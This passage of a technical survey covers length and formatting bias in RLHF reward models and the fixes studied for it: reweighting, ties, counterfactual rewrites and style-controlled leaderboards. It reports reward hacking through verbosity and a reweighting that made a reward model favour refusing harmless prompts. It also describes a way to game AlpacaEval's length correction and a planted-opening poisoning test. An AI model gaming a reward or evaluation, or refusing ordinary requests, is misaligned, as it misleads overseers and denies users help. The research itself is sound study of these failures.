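From these records they compute the susceptibility of each benchmark loss to each training pair:

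$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big)$$

Here φ_i is the loss on part i of the benchmark, ℓ_j is the loss on training pair j, and L is the average training loss. If versions of the model that do unusually well on a training pair also do well on Hard pairs, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, so giving that training pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The Skywork data includes 8,304 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter style bias. As hoped, giving these pairs more weight tends to raise the loss on Easy chat pairs and lower it on Hard ones.

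The next step runs this calculation backwards. The researchers choose a target dμ, a list of desired changes in the benchmark losses. Their main target is (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy pairs, a somewhat lower one on Normal pairs and a lower one on Hard pairs. The weights are

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu\big)_j$$

where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of the susceptibility matrix and α sets the strength. Many sets of weights could produce the desired changes, and the pseudo-inverse picks the one that departs least from equal weights. The calculation assumes small changes, but the changes here are about as large as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on it only for the direction and find the strength by trial.

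Finally, they train a new reward model on the weighted pairs. Most weights are near 1, but 5.3% are negative. For those pairs, they swap the chosen and rejected responses and use the weight's absolute value. They describe the swap as a heuristic, since it can have a much larger effect than the formula specifies. For example, if the model scores the original winner higher by a margin of 2, the effect is 7.4 times what it should be. Because the weights vary, the effective sample size is roughly three-quarters of the dataset.

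The results below are averages over five training runs. The fifteen-loss version sets a separate target for each combination of difficulty and subject. RewardBench 2 is another benchmark with different prompts.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three losses, main target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
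| Three losses, milder target | 80.8% | 69.8% | 51.5% | 67.4% | 77.2% |
| Fifteen losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the main target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones. A fall on Easy pairs was intended, because the original model got some of them right only by preferring the more elaborate style. Accuracy on Normal pairs, where the styles match, fell slightly. Patterning thus made the model rely less on style but no better at recognising correct answers. On Hard pairs, accuracy rose by 36 points in chat and 14 in mathematics, but by only 0.3 in code. The overall gain on Hard pairs is similar to the best reported for SteerRM, a method covered in a later section that edits a finished model's internal activations.

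### A regression traced to 2,112 pairs

The main target had one serious side effect, which was lower accuracy on harmless prompts that look alarming. RM-Bench includes 157 of these, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the correct response is to answer them. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy pairs for these prompts and from 92.2% to 75.4% on the Normal pairs.

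Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause of the fall on Easy pairs. They found 2,112 training pairs, under 3% of the data, in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen response was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had their labels swapped, so that training rewarded the refusal. When the researchers reset all 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, the fall on Easy pairs shrank from 44 points to 13, and the overall gain on Hard pairs grew slightly.

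A developer can inspect this overcorrection. An answer to a harmless question is naturally longer than a refusal, so a correction against length also discourages answering. Pairs with a similar gap in length but no refusal also received low weights, and the researchers estimate that length explains about 60% of the reduction. The fifteen-loss target largely avoided the problem, with a fall of only 1.7 points on the same Easy pairs, but it swapped the labels of 18.1% of the training pairs and lost more accuracy on RewardBench 2.

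Wang and colleagues also tested whether simple weights based on length would work as well. Accuracy rose to 72.0% on Hard pairs but fell to 46.3% on Easy ones, and it dropped by 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. This is a weak test of length weighting because they used a very steep formula to match the scale of the patterning weights. Within the range where it applied, the formula reversed the label whenever the chosen response's advantage in words was more than about 0.4 standard deviations above average. They acknowledge that a gentler formula might work better. They did not include ordinary balancing, which reverses no labels, in the comparison.

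The weights transfer well between related models. Weights from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 16.0 points in the 2-billion version and 13.6 in the 27-billion version, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. A developer could therefore calculate the weights once and use them for a whole family of models, which matters because the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips and every new target requires another full training run.

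The method aims to change the losses on 1,327 RM-Bench prompts, and the main results come from the same prompts. They therefore show that patterning can change scores on a chosen benchmark, but they are weaker evidence about style bias elsewhere. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although the researchers consulted it when choosing the target and the strength. They did not select or train a policy with any of the patterned reward models, so it is unknown whether such a policy would write shorter or plainer answers. As a next step, they propose replacing the benchmark losses with measurements of the policy's own behaviour, which would let the weights target reward hacking directly.

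## Adding pairs that differ only in the nuisance feature

Developers can write new pairs that differ only in the nuisance feature instead of reweighting existing pairs. For example, they might take the two-sentence answer about stale bread, add a heading and bold type without changing its wording, and train the reward model on the two versions as a tie. Any difference between the two scores must then come from the formatting.

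Unlike the equally long responses discussed earlier, which leave the value of length undetermined, these pairs hold quality fixed and vary the nuisance feature. If m is the margin between the two versions, the loss on a tie is

$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

With a target probability of 0.5, the loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when both responses get the same reward, and it rises to 1.13 when their rewards differ by 2. Picking the winner of each tie at random gives the same loss on average, so developers can train on ties with ordinary preference-training code.

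Developers can also label the version with the nuisance feature as the loser. The loss then keeps falling as the model's penalty for the feature grows, so training can push the feature's weight below zero and make the model score responses lower for being formatted.

The hard part is finding two responses that differ in style but not in quality. Researchers have borrowed responses from other prompts, rewritten responses with a language model, and looked for pairs that are about equally good.

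### Responses borrowed from other prompts

In 2024, Liu and colleagues avoided rewriting altogether. Their robust reward model, RRM, learns from an ordinary preference dataset that they shuffled twice, so that each prompt comes with its own two responses and four that belong to other prompts. Six responses make 15 possible pairs. Suppose the prompt about bread has a formatted answer that won and a two-sentence answer that lost, and the borrowed responses are two guides to resetting a router and two cover letters:

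| Pair shown with the bread prompt | Label | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The two bread answers | The original winner wins | 1 |
| A bread answer and a borrowed response | The bread answer wins | 8 |
| Two borrowed responses | Tie | 6 |

The two-sentence answer lost its only original comparison but now wins four, some against longer and more elaborate text. Across the whole dataset, every response appears equally often as an on-topic winner and as a borrowed loser, so the eight on-topic wins have no length imbalance on average. The ties have no length imbalance on average either. If developers used all 15 pairs, the mean length difference between winners and losers would fall to a fifteenth of its original value.

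Most of the added pairs are too easy to be useful, since any reward model can distinguish an on-topic response from an off-topic one. Liu and colleagues therefore scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, so an off-topic response stayed in the data only if the model gave it at least a 20% chance of winning. With the 700,000 original pairs included, the new dataset had 2.4 million pairs, and its winning responses were shorter on average than its losing ones.

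They trained both reward models from Gemma-2-9b-it, in a form that reads two responses together and predicts which is better. On RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known winners, average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The gain came from the deliberately difficult chat pairs (51.5% to 65.6%) and from safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The effect on policies was larger:

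| Policy | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.87% | 50.14% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.68% | 53.19% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |

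With DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose by 19 points and the ordinary win rate by only 2, with responses 29% shorter. Because the judge is biased towards long answers, keeping the ordinary win rate steady with shorter responses is a real improvement, but the 19-point gain mostly reflects the reduction in length.

The ties contributed little to this gain. A version trained without them reached 51.73% on the length-controlled measure and did slightly better on another chat benchmark, so most of the gain must have come from the pairs that compare an on-topic response with an off-topic one.

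In another test, Liu and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added it to a random share of a policy's samples and applied best-of-n selection. RRM selected responses with the opening less often than the ordinary reward model did.

### What off-topic responses can and cannot teach

Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the added pairs removes any causal effect of style on the label, because such an effect would contradict those pairs' labels. But a reward model can fit those labels and still be biased. Suppose it gives every off-topic response a score of 0, and every on-topic response a score of 5 plus its quality plus 0.01 per token. Two off-topic responses tie and an on-topic response nearly always beats an off-topic one, but longer on-topic responses still get a bonus. Training on the original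 pairs, which make up 29% of the data and keep their labels, would even reinforce that bonus. This can't happen in a linear model with fixed features, because length has the same weight for every response. The policy results suggest that a real network falls somewhere in between, applying much of what it learns from off-topic pairs to on-topic responses.

Some biases exist only in relation to a prompt. A response is sycophantic because it endorses what this user believes, so moving it to an unrelated prompt removes the sycophancy along with the relevance. A reward model also can't learn from borrowed responses that a summary should be shorter than a tutorial, or how to find a mistake in a calculation, because topic alone determines which response is preferred in the added comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that reasoning accuracy fell because style matters less in mathematics and code,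 but that would explain a lack of improvement better than a four-point drop.

The labelling rules also assume that a rejected response is still acceptable. If the prompt asks for help with a crime and the rejected response provides it, the rules still label that response as better than a harmless cover letter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested RRM on UltraFeedback, a smaller dataset. Safety accuracy fell from 77.5% to 74.7% with the same type of reward model but rose from 69.3% to 73.1% with a Bradley-Terry model, so the harm is not consistent.

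Crome changes the construction in two ways. It moves both responses in a pair to the same unrelated prompt and labels them a tie, so the pair keeps the stylistic differences that occur between competing answers. It also adds pairs that differ in quality. A language model lists the attributes that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites a response to improve or damage one of them, and the better version is labeled as preferred. As in RRM, a filter keeps the pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

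With Gemma-2-9B-IT and pairwise comparison, the ordinary model reached 81.2% accuracy on RewardBench, RRM 82.5% and Crome 87.8%. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety and reasoning, where training on off-topic responses helps least. Part of the lead also came from using Gemini 2.0 Flash to do the rewriting. With the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT, the lead shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. In best-of-32 selection, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 45.5% of comparisons and RRM's in 22.0%, with the rest tied, but this comparison did not correct for length.

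Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between a response and its paraphrase. These worked better than having no ties, but the ties with unrelated prompts did better on RewardBench. The researchers explain that a paraphrase may accidentally change the content, and that its small changes in wording don't resemble the variety of styles a policy produces.

### Rewriting twice

Accidental changes are a problem for measurement as well as training. To find out whether a reward model favours cheerful reviews, a researcher might ask a language model to make each gloomy review cheerful and then compare the scores. But language models also correct typing errors and tidy the grammar, so the researcher would wrongly attribute the effect of these corrections to cheerfulness.

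Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. For a response y that has the feature, the procedure is:

1. Ask a language model to remove the feature and change nothing else, which gives y′.
2. Ask it to put the feature back into y′, which gives y″.
3. Record the difference in reward between the two rewrites, r(x, y″) − r(x, y′), and ignore the original.

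If a response lacks the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The reward for the version without the feature is again subtracted from the reward for the version with it. The average difference over many responses estimates the feature's effect. The language model corrects the spelling in both versions, so the correction cancels out in the subtraction.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They inserted typing errors only into the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening and corrected the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening, and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect is therefore −2.0, and the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate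 moved further from zero as the researchers added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the accidental changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model tends to add claims when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. The double rewrite therefore still measures length together with some content.

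RATE's double-rewrite estimates of length bias in several leading reward models were much smaller than estimates from simply comparing long responses with short ones. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That conclusion is too strong for RLHF as a whole, because the policies that Singhal and colleagues trained gained most of their reward by writing more. Still, the gap between the estimates is a good reason to distrust the correlation between length and score as a measure of the bias or of whether a remedy worked. One reward model designed to reduce length bias showed less improvement under RATE than under the simple comparison.

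### Five biases and their counterexamples

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) used the double rewrite to test for five biases: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). For each bias, they made 100 pairs of a base response and a version that exaggerated the feature, and had three people judge each pair. They then compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork dataset, and three commercial language models acting as judges.

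Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. Overall, skew was above 60% and miscalibration was 39.4%. A high skew is not always an error. The models' preference for lists was the strongest, at 89.5%, but people liked lists nearly as much, and the reward models' miscalibration on structure was the lowest of the five features. Their miscalibration on jargon and vagueness exceeded 50%, which is worse than chance.

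To find the source of the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 Skywork training pairs. When only one of the two responses had list structure, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The reward models amplified these modest imbalances. On the test pairs, the average correlation between the features and the preferred response was +0.36 for a reward model but −0.12 for people, who if anything slightly disliked the features.

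The remedy is to add counterexamples to the training data. The researchers selected Skywork pairs in which neither response had the bias and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response so that it did. The original chosen response remained the preferred one. They mixed these pairs with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena and continued training the reward models on the combined data.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, while RewardBench scores barely changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With 100 pairs per bias, a change of three or four points means that each model's preference changed on only a few pairs.

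Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy less than people did. The design of the pairs makes this likely. The biased response is always the rejected one and was already the worse of the two, so the pair differs in quality as well as in the nuisance feature. A reward model can lower its loss by recognising quality or by penalising lists, and nothing in the pairs limits the penalty to the right size.

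The rewriting creates another asymmetry because GPT-4o has edited every loser and none of the winners. A reward model could therefore learn to penalise traces of GPT-4o's editing. The test pairs would not reveal this, because GPT-4o rewrote both sides of them. In a tie, accidental changes of style are harmless because the model learns to ignore them too, so only accidental changes in quality are a problem.

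Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* did, but addressed only length. The researchers took 50,000 pairs in which the longer response had won and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each response to match the other's length while keeping its content. In 47% of the pairs, a reference reward model reversed its ranking for most of the rewritten versions. The researchers treated the original rankings of those pairs as length bias and trained on the reversed ones. They also added pairs in which a response beat an equally long version with worse content.

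This procedure depends heavily on the rewrites preserving the original content. If the longer response won because it contained more information, cutting it to the length of the other response may remove what made it better, which would make the reversed label wrong. A classifier checked whether the rewrites kept that content, but it rejected only about 1,000 of 474,000.

The corrected reward model matched human preferences on 49% of the Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter response, up from 25%. On RewardBench it scored 51%, up from 49%. Both scores are close to chance, so the training seems to have removed the preference for length without teaching the model much about quality. Removing that preference can evidently make a reward model more useful for training a policy, even when the model is still poor at distinguishing good content from bad. After PPO with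 the corrected reward, the policy's length-controlled win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for the policy trained on the uncorrected reward. The ordinary win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, and responses were 45% shorter.

### Why ties act on style alone

In tie training, Moya and colleagues add pairs of equally good responses with a randomly chosen winner and leave the loss unchanged. Their analysis extends the earlier equation for the weights on which training settles. With k ties for every ordinary pair, it becomes

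$$(\Sigma + kT)\,w = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

where μ and Σ describe the ordinary pairs, as before, and T is the matrix of average squares and products of the feature differences in the ties. The ties add nothing to the right-hand side, because a random winner makes their average difference zero. In T, every entry that involves quality is also zero, because the two responses in a tie are equally good. What remains is the variation in the spurious features.

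The larger a diagonal entry of this matrix, the more steeply the loss rises as the corresponding weight moves away from its best value. Ties thus act like a penalty on large weights, but only for features on which equally good responses differ, whereas an ordinary penalty would also shrink the quality weight.

Tied pairs with randomly assigned winners pull the length weight toward zero. Suppose the weight is 0.27 and one response in a tied pair is longer by one unit. The model then gives the longer response a 57% probability of winning. If the longer response wins, the update raises the weight in proportion to the remaining 43%. If the shorter one wins, the update lowers the weight in proportion to 57%. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the weight falls on average until it reaches zero.

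Take the two-feature example with biased annotators, and let the ties have a length difference with a variance of 1, the same as in the ordinary pairs. The last column starts instead from the case where balancing had forced the mean length difference to zero:

| Ties per ordinary pair | Quality weight | Length weight | Length weight after forced balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.27 | −0.53 |
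| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.11 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.05 | −0.11 |

Adding an equal number of ties cuts the length weight from 0.27 to 0.11. The quality weight rises a little because the model now uses quality for some of the predictions it had based on length. Unlike balancing and counterexamples, ties pull the length weight towards zero from either side and leave it there if it is already zero, so they also undo part of any overcorrection.

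Ties lower the length weight without lowering the quality weight only if the model measures quality accurately. In the earlier case, annotators judge quality alone, but the model's measure of quality contains as much noise as signal. Two equally good responses will then differ in measured quality, so ties penalise the quality weight too. If the noise is independent in the two responses, adding an equal number of ties lowers the length weight from 0.23 to 0.14, but it also lowers the quality weight from 0.34 to 0.24. The length weight therefore falls only from 67% to 57% of the quality weight. Ties made by lightly editing one response would do better, because the model's error is likely to be similar for both versions.

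Moya and colleagues tested ties on the two larger experiments described earlier. In the neural network, making ties a quarter of the training set raised accuracy with the spurious relation reversed from about 25% to about 70%, and accuracy on data like the training data didn't suffer. In the hotel task, they looked for pairs of hotels with almost the same value but very different irrelevant attributes:

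| Training data for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Similar data | Irrelevant attributes unrelated to value | Relation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Extra data alone does not explain the gain, because ties whose irrelevant attributes differed little raised the last figure only to 77%. The paired hotels were only nearly equal in value, so near-ties are enough. But the task is artificial, the model is small, and the researchers knew the true value of every hotel. Nobody seems to have shown yet that random-winner ties reduce padding or excess formatting in a policy that writes its own answers.

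### Choosing the ties

Ties differ in how much they help. If a model already gives two tied responses the same score, training on them changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026) describes how to choose a small number of useful ties from a large pool.

Their more exact rule estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much the model's overall reliance on spurious features would change if the tie received slightly more weight in training. It requires the gradient of each tie's loss and an estimate of the curvature of the whole training loss. The cheaper rule needs only the scores:

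1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs.
2. Compute its margin on every candidate tie.
3. Keep the k ties with the largest margins, ignoring the sign.
4. Train a new model from the start on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties, picking each tie's winner at random.

A large margin on a tie means that style alone is changing the score. If the style differences in the pool are normally distributed with the same pattern of variation as in the training data, adding a tie with margin m should reduce the model's reliance on style by an expected amount proportional to m·tanh(m/2). The expected reduction is therefore about 90 times as large for a tie with a margin of 1 as for one with a margin of 0.1.

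The researchers tested both rules with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In a new version of the hotel task, they made ties by giving the better hotel the irrelevant attributes of another. In a second task, the safe response to a risky prompt always won and usually contained more emojis, and they made ties by deleting the emojis from the winner. The test data reversed both patterns. With 500 ties, accuracy in the hotel task was 74.6% when the researchers picked the ties at random and 92.1% when they used the margin rule. In the emoji task, the margin rule raised it from 59.3% to 68.4%. On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones, and on emojis, 500 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The margin rule did about as well as the influence rule on hotels and better on emojis, with less computation.

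The margin rule reduces only the training on ties, since the developer must still build the whole pool, score it and train twice. It could also make the model worse outside such controlled tasks. A large margin may mean that the model is biased, or that the pair is not a tie and the model has detected a real difference in quality. Suppose one candidate in twenty has such a difference and a margin of 2, while style gives the other margins a standard deviation of 0.5. Half of the 10% of candidates with the largest margins would then be false ties, and training on them would lead the model to ignore quality. A developer could reduce the risk by having people check the selected pairs again, which is practical because there are few of them. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties.

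### Who decides that two responses are equal

Somebody has to judge that two responses are equally good, and that judge may have the same weakness for style as the annotators who supplied the labels. In the linear model, the consequences can be worked out exactly. Suppose the judge adds to a response's quality c times its length and declares a tie when the totals match. In every such tie, the longer response is worse by c for each extra unit of length. Training pushes the margin on these pairs to zero, which happens when

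$$w_\ell = c\,w_q$$

The ties therefore teach the model the judge's own trade-off between length and quality. For the biased annotators in the example, that trade-off is 0.4, the ratio of 0.27 to 0.67. If the same annotators also pick the ties, the objection is correct, because the reward model already gives every tie a margin of zero and adding any number of them leaves the length weight at 0.27.

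Someone other than the original labeller can judge which pairs are ties. Most labels record how good a response looks after a quick reading. A slower assessment, with the facts checked and the code run, still measures how good a response looks, but it follows real quality more closely. Pairs that tie on the careful assessment will often differ in first impressions, and training on them weakens the model's reliance on those impressions. With a careful judge whose rate is 0.1, adding an equal number of ties lowers the length weight to 0.15 and raises the quality weight to 0.73. Adding more ties moves the ratio of length weight to quality weight towards 0.1 but never below it, so tie training can bring a reward model's reliance on length close to that of the best available judge, but no lower.

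Errors that the quick and careful assessments share will remain, and they may be common. For example, neither assessment would catch a false claim that a search engine can't settle. In such cases the labels themselves are wrong, whereas tie training was designed for cases where the labels are right but the model uses the wrong feature to predict them.

Picking the winner of a close pair at random keeps the judge's biases out of the label, though they can still affect which pairs count as ties. If a careful judge picks the winner instead, a slight preference for style is most likely to decide the outcome in these close pairs. If the longer response wins most of them, the new labels strengthen the bias they were meant to reduce.

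Some annotation projects have already collected pairs that could serve this purpose. HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, discarded the pairs on which its annotators had no overall preference. Developers could pick winners at random for such pairs and train on them without further annotation. But they would have to accept how the annotators weighed one feature against another, and those annotators had been instructed to reward good formatting. A developer who wants formatting to have zero weight would do better to rewrite responses in a different format and ask checkers only whether the content has changed. That question is narrower than which answer is better, and a checker who likes headings can still answer it correctly.

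## Fitting the nuisance feature as a separate term

A developer can also leave the pairs alone and change the model that explains the labels. As in ordinary regression, the nuisance feature gets its own term. The developer estimates how strongly the labels depend on it and leaves the term out when scoring responses. For length, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B) + \gamma z\big)$$

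where z measures how much longer A is than B, and γ is the coefficient for length. Statisticians call an added variable such as z a covariate.

Suppose 1,000 people compare answers from two chatbots, A and B. A's answer is longer in 800 of the comparisons and wins 560 of them (70%). B's answer is longer in the other 200, of which A wins 100 (50%). A's overall win rate is 66%. Let z be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, and let d be the difference in strength between the chatbots. The log-odds of 70% and 50% are 0.85 and 0, so

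$$d + \gamma = 0.85, \qquad d - \gamma = 0$$

and both d and γ are about 0.42. Setting z to zero leaves a win rate of σ(0.42), or 60%. Of A's 16-point lead over an even chance, length accounts for about 6 points. A developer who believed that half of the bonus for length was deserved could fix the coefficient at 0.21 when scoring, instead of dropping it.

### Style control on leaderboards

Chatbot Arena normally gives each language model one Bradley-Terry strength, estimated from users' votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's operators added four covariates: the number of tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. They fit

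$$\hat\beta,\hat\gamma = \arg\min_{\beta,\gamma}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{BCE}\big(\sigma(X_i^{\top}\beta + Z_i^{\top}\gamma),\, Y_i\big)$$

where BCE is binary cross-entropy, the same logistic loss that trains reward models. For vote i, X_i has a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and zeros elsewhere. Y_i is 1 if the left-hand model won, and Z_i holds the style differences. The style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths β.

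LMSYS calculates each style difference as (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the two answers' values, and then normalises it. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
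| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one has a 56% chance of beating it, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists has a 51% chance. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression omits length, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer, so the coefficient includes part of length's effect.

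With all four features in the regression, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th, while the leading model stayed first. Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th when the regression controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone.

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and may miss confounders such as chain-of-thought explanations, which can make answers to reasoning questions both longer and better. The regression doesn't measure answer quality, so it can remove credit for real quality when it adjusts for length. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

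In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and the number of emojis to the regression, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into five tones. Length still had a coefficient of 0.238. The coefficients for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, with neutral at −0.026, and the emoji coefficient was close to zero. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

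Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of votes. The site, now called Arena, suggests that some users had asked for negative answers, with prompts such as "Roast me". A single coefficient per tone averages the tone's effect over all prompts, including these.

The tone labels also overlap with content. LMArena's example of a very negative answer is a reply to someone who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. It correctly says that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. The coefficient for that tone therefore mixes the effect of bluntness with the effect of contradicting the user.

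Arena still maintains a style-controlled ranking for text. When andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the public dataset lacked Gemini Flash 3.5, a model in the website's top ten, a staff member updated the table by hand. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new models and changes up to 26 October 2026. Another leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, has adopted the same approach. Its Bradley-Terry model includes length, Markdown and loading time. Loading time is not part of the answer but can affect a vote.

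### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

The length-controlled win rate comes from a similar regression, but the votes come from a language model and every opponent is the same baseline. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, Dubois and colleagues fit

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta\ell)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\kappa_x\right)$$

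where Δℓ is the difference in length between the two answers. The θ terms are the models' general strengths. κ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ terms allow a model to do relatively better or worse on difficult instructions. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping the two models still turns a win rate of 30% into 70%.

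The tanh function flattens out. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and two gives 0.96, so extra length beyond that hardly changes the prediction. Chatbot Arena's regression has one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval's has a separate φ for each. AlpacaEval estimates the difficulties once, from all models together, and then fits the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard leaves the older scores unchanged.

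A separate length coefficient gives developers a way to cheat. Suppose a model wins 60% of the time on half of the instructions and 20% on the other half, for an average of 40%. Its developer cuts the weaker answers down to a few words, and they now almost always lose. Because the short answers lose and the full-length answers win 60% of the time, a regression without the difficulty term would attribute the losses to length and estimate a corrected win rate of 60%. Dubois and colleagues counter this with a weak penalty on the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes poor results first to the model's strength and only then to length.

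The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF, as one would expect if their developers had optimised for a judge that favoured long answers.

### Why a reward model needs an extra constraint

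A leaderboard's strengths are constants, so they cannot change with the length of an individual answer. A reward model reads the answer and can work out the length for itself. For any number c,

$$r(x,y) + \gamma\,\ell(y) = \big[r(x,y) + c\,\ell(y)\big] + (\gamma - c)\,\ell(y)$$

Both sides fit the labels equally well, but the part in square brackets, which the developer keeps, rewards length by a different amount for each c. Adding a length term to a reward model is therefore not enough to keep length out of the bracketed part.

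Early methods did this in three ways. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, fixed the coefficient in advance. If every token costs α in the reward, repeating the DPO derivation gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(\ell^{+} - \ell^{-})\big)$$

where m is the usual DPO margin and ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. With α = 0.01, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer starts with a predicted win probability of 73%, and one that is 100 tokens shorter starts with 27%. At the beginning of training, the pair with the shorter winner therefore moves the policy 2.7 times as strongly. The length term plays no part once training is over, because the policy generates text without it.

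*Loose lips sink ships* used a product of experts in 2023, with one model for the reward and another for the length bias. Multiplying the two models' win probabilities and rescaling the products to sum to 1 is the same as adding the models' log-odds. The method is therefore the covariate regression with the length model's margin in place of γz. Developers keep only the reward model after training.

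*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives one network two output heads, one for quality and one for length. It penalises the Pearson correlation between the quality score and length, and uses only the quality head to train the policy.

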